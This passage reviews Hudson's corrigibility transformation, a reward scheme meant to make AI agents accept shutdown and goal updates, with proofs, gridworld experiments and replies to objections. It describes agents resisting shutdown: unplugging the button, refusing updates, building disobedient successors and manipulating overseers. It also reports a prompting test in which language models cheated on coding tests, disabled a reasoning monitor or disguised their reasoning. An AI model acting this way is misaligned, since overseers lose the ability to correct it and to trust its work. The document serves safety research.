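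3. **Pay for both versions as if the agent refused.** Working now earns 10 and unplugging earns 9, whether or not the agent accepts a shutdown.
4. **Add a small bonus δ for accepting.** This breaks the tie.

The finished reward for taking action a in state s is

R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a_0) if i = 0

where Q is the total discounted reward that the original goal predicts. With δ = 0.1, the example comes out as follows:

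| Action | Original goal, with the option to refuse | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the button and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent works, leaves the button plugged in and shuts down if asked. In theory, any positive δ is enough, whereas a fixed shutdown payoff needed careful tuning. Unlike that payoff, δ rewards the agent for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not anybody presses the button, so the agent has no reason to provoke a press.

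Q must also be calculated as if the agent will keep refusing at every later step. If the calculation had the agent accepting a press tomorrow, unplugging the button today would again score higher, at 9 against 5. The agent therefore always chooses its actions as if it will refuse every update from then on, even though it accepts each one. Sometimes an update would serve the original goal better than refusing it, for instance because it also makes the agent more capable. The designers can then use the higher of Q(s, a_0) and Q(s, a_1).

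Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is "basic", meaning that its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent holds. Until the first update signal arrives, an agent with the transformed goal scores exactly as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues the original goal and can refuse updates. It scores better than the agent that couldn't refuse and gave up 1 unit of reward to unplug the button. The proof extends to agents that see only part of their surroundings, provided they can observe their own goal. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal scores better on the original goal when performance is measured in an environment where proper updates never take effect.

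These comparisons leave out what happens when an update does come. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 1 before noon, or invest and get 3 afterwards, and there is a 90% chance of shutdown at noon. The agent values investing at 3, as if it would refuse the shutdown, so it invests and gets 0.3 on average. Another corrigible goal might favour the early reward, but the definition forbids any corrigible goal from making the agent switch plans because shutdown has become more likely.

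### A refusal the agent could really make

Under do(no press), an agent imagines that something holds the button up. Hudson's agent instead expects presses at their real frequency and for the usual reasons. It supposes only that it would refuse them, which it could in fact do. Designers can check its predictions by letting it refuse an update and observing what follows. Hudson's approach also avoids relying on very unlikely events, which Hudson criticises in Thornley's agents. The agent needs no false beliefs either. It can know that it will accept, because its reward depends on the value of refusing and not on what it expects to do.

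In the example of the coin and the mechanical arm, watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, tails leads to a button press, but a run with tails is worth 0 even if the agent refuses to shut down. Building the arm is therefore also worth 5, and the agent won't build it if doing so loses any value. The agent also has no reason to remove a mechanism that presses the button on heads. A plan to wreck a laboratory on tails is worth −45.

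A correction function that gives the agent the value each particular run would have had produces the same figures, but it seemed to require equations for individual cases. Hudson's agent can learn what refusing an update leads to by trying it.

The two methods also share a serious fault. In the bomb example, an agent that imagines refusing shutdown expects the overseer to respond with bombs, so it gives up 0.5 to pacify people in advance, even though it will accept any shutdown request that still comes.

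Hudson's definition permits this because it covers only the designated channels. It can't cover a channel such as a bomb, because nobody can give an agent the option to refuse a bomb without penalty. Hudson hopes that an agent will have less reason to fight the other channels if it expects people to try the designated ones first. That would help if the agent valued its actions as if it would accept the update, but it values them as if it will refuse, so it has to plan for whatever people do after a refusal.

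The transformed agent uses the real odds of a button press, so unlike Armstrong's 2015 agent, it won't risk a million paperclips to win one. But it does take a variant of the bookmaker's bet on a jammed button, in which it wins 20 paperclips if it keeps running after a press and loses one otherwise. At the same odds as before, an agent that refused to shut down would come out ahead, but the transformed agent accepts every shutdown and so loses a paperclip each time it bets.

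### What the transformation needs

Blocking an update has to carry some penalty for the agent. If unplugging the button carried none, the agent would score 10.1 whether it worked with the button plugged in or unplugged, and it might do either. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore advises designers to build the update channels so that disrupting them carries at least a slight penalty. This does not help when the agent gains something else from the disruption. In Carey and Everitt's example, where manipulating the overseer earns a small bonus, the transformed agent would manipulate the overseer and obey whatever request remained. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and looks to separate work on cautious agents for a remedy.

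The refusal also has to be reliable. If it failed after one press in five, working would be worth 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 9, no more than unplugging the button. Hudson addresses this by having the agent predict what would follow a successful refusal. As long as refusals nearly always succeed, conditioning on success barely changes the agent's other predictions.

To make refusal reliable, the designers must give the agent a real veto over its own shutdown. If training gives the agent the wrong goal, it can use that veto. A backup that the agent can't refuse would protect the overseer, but it would be outside the designated channels, and the agent would have a reason to disable it.

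In a complex task, nobody can write down Q, so Hudson proposes training a "critic", a second output of the agent's own neural network, to predict it. The critic and the part that chooses actions share most of their parameters, so Hudson thinks it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the agent's beliefs. When no signal arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, so the critic can learn about both from one run. But to learn what follows a refused signal, it needs runs in which the agent refuses one. An agent that has learned to always accept no longer produces such runs, so Hudson suggests keeping a small chance of refusal.

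A critic trained only for accuracy might also steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two critics play a zero-sum game, which keeps the incentive for accuracy but removes the incentive to influence which action the agent takes.

The performance results also depend on the assumption that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Holtman's proof needed a similar assumption. Hudson expects that violations of this assumption in practice would mostly favour the transformed agent, since people may cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct.

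### Interruptions and tampering

The transformed agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. This makes its goal **interruptible**, Hudson's term for a corrigible goal under which the best actions stay the same even if a proper update might cut an action short. An overseer can stop a dangerous action halfway through without reducing the agent's reward, because the agent has already received it.

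The same timing removes a reason for the agent to rewrite its own goal. Suppose training goes slightly wrong and the agent comes to value whatever number its reward function produces. An ordinary agent would then want to install a function that produces enormous numbers. Hudson calls this goal tampering. Hudson's test for it caps the value of every state in which the goal has changed at what that state would be worth with the goal intact. If the cap changes the agent's best actions, the goal encourages tampering. A transformed goal passes the test, even when training has distorted it, because any edit comes too late to affect the current reward and the agent doesn't care about the next reward.

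Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, a goal can have either property only if it is "non-consequentialist". The term is a little misleading because, although the reward can't depend on what the action actually causes, it can depend on a prediction of the consequences. In the transformed goal, the reward depends only on that prediction and δ.

### Successors

The basic transformation does not help satisfy D4. In the construction example, an agent that values actions as if it would refuse every shutdown still builds the machines that do not respond to the button, to gain 0.01.

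Hudson therefore defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create have recursively corrigible goals. To construct such a goal, the designers first penalise every action that creates an agent without one, then apply the transformation. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of Q. If the construction agent's options range from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 reduces the value of building the disobedient machines from 100 to −1, so the agent builds the obedient ones.

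In its valuation, the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of its successors. An obedient successor then loses nothing by being open to correction, and the penalty has to offset only the extra effort of making it obedient. Hudson's performance theorem compares the result with the penalised goal, so the lost 0.01 doesn't appear in it.

All this assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson has no general definition of creating an agent, and suggests that for now designers could list actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. If the heavy machinery runs on ordinary control software that nobody trained on any goal, the list would not cover it.

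### Gridworld experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a target square. On the way it crosses two tiles, each of which triggers a shutdown 90% of the time. Only one tile is a designated channel, and most of the agents tested can refuse its signals. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other.

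Hudson compared five kinds of training over 64 runs each. With both tiles active, the trained agents behaved as follows:

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed goal, δ = 8 | 89% | 3% |

Since the designated tile sends a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every signal. When the tile was already off, they all reached the target. As the theory predicts, the agents that couldn't refuse mostly went for the button.

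The row with the reward of 128 calls for some caution, because the gap in the table partly reflects how quickly each kind of agent could learn. Shutting down earned the agents in that row four times as much as the target, yet they still refused 75% of the time. All the agents first practised routes on which they refused every signal, and then had only 1,024 further episodes to learn otherwise. The transformed agents had an advantage because they earned δ on every step for accepting, while the others earned their reward only when a shutdown happened.

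In the second world, the agent earns 1 for every piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, standard agents refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents that could not refuse avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces compared with 7.82 for standard agents. They also collected one-third fewer pieces of ripe fruit.

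The transformed agents accepted the update in 98% of cases where fruit was plentiful and 95% where it was scarce. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted it in 96% of cases where fruit was plentiful, but only 74% where it was scarce. According to Hudson's comparison of the policies, these agents also often passed over ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit, which would be a form of button-causing. But an appendix to the same paper reports that they didn't learn to do this, so the evidence is unclear.

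### Asking language models to act as if they would refuse

The third experiment used prompts instead of training. Hudson tested Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo on 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. In the prompt, he told the models to cheat, warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected the plan to cheat, and mentioned that disguising their reasoning could help.

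In two versions of the prompt, the goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, with or without a command that disabled the monitor. The third version offered the command but told the model to act as though it would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| | No command | Command available | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
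| Passed the tests by cheating | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. GLM-5-Turbo always disabled the monitor when it could and GPT-OSS-120B did so in a third of cases, but neither ever did under the transformed goal. Nearly all the disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, which tried it 42% of the time when it had no command and 0.2% under the transformed goal. The attempts at disguise didn't work, since the monitor caught nearly every cheat in all three conditions.

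The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of the transformed goal while still doing the task. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because the third prompt explicitly tells the models to leave the monitor on and drops the instruction not to get caught. Hudson didn't test a prompt that only forbade disabling the monitor and disguising the reasoning, which might have worked as well. Training a language model on the transformed reward is still future work.

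### Objections and replies

Hudson notes that the paper grew out of an online post, where a commenter doubted that the method suits current training. Developers mostly train language models by adjusting the probabilities of their actions directly, without estimating Q. Hudson replied that a critic can score a sample of possible actions, and training can then favour those that score above the average. For language models, it may be enough to estimate the value of the situation before and after each action.

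The commenter also pointed out that the agent has to spend many training steps in an environment where it refuses updates, which seems safe only in simulation. Hudson answered that a pretrained model that understands the world well would need fewer steps, and that training any very capable agent outside a simulation raises the same problem. The first point is reasonable, but the second is incomplete, because this method requires some refusals that a designer using another method could avoid altogether.

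The commenter also objected to Hudson's assumption that the agent uses causal decision theory, since language models can reason in other ways. An agent that treats its present choice as evidence about its choices at other steps might act to raise its rewards at those steps too, which would end its myopia and give it long-term aims again. Hudson expects training to select for causal reasoning and would train for it explicitly if that did not happen, but concedes that such training might not be robust.

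The commenter added that trained models don't necessarily pursue the reward they were trained on. Hudson agreed, but argued that a model that pursues no goal has little reason to resist updates, and that the transformed reward reinforces accepting them at every step anyway. Neither reply covers a model that pursues some other long-term goal. Such a model would have a reason to resist updates, and might accept them during training only because training rewards it. Hudson hopes that myopia and acceptance are present from the start, before such a goal can form.

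In the comments on Hudson's earlier post *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reader asked why the requirements didn't cover manipulation of the programmers. Hudson replied that manipulation belongs to the separate problem of safe exploration, because its effects would be drastic and permanent. Hudson added that an agent indifferent to changes in its goal could also prefer not to manipulate people. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Hudson conceded that the tools for keeping an AI's actions reversible and low-impact don't exist yet. Hudson thinks training against particular kinds of manipulation is probably feasible, but that a safe agent would have to avoid every kind.

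Another commenter argued that an AI built to follow instructions needs no separate corrigibility, since people can instruct it to shut down or change. Hudson gave the counterexample of an agent that prioritizes earlier instructions over later ones. Nobody could then instruct that agent to reverse the order. The commenter replied that careful developers would notice such problems while they could still rework the system. They eventually agreed that an agent close enough to the intended goal would help people correct the rest, but disagreed about how close it would have to be.
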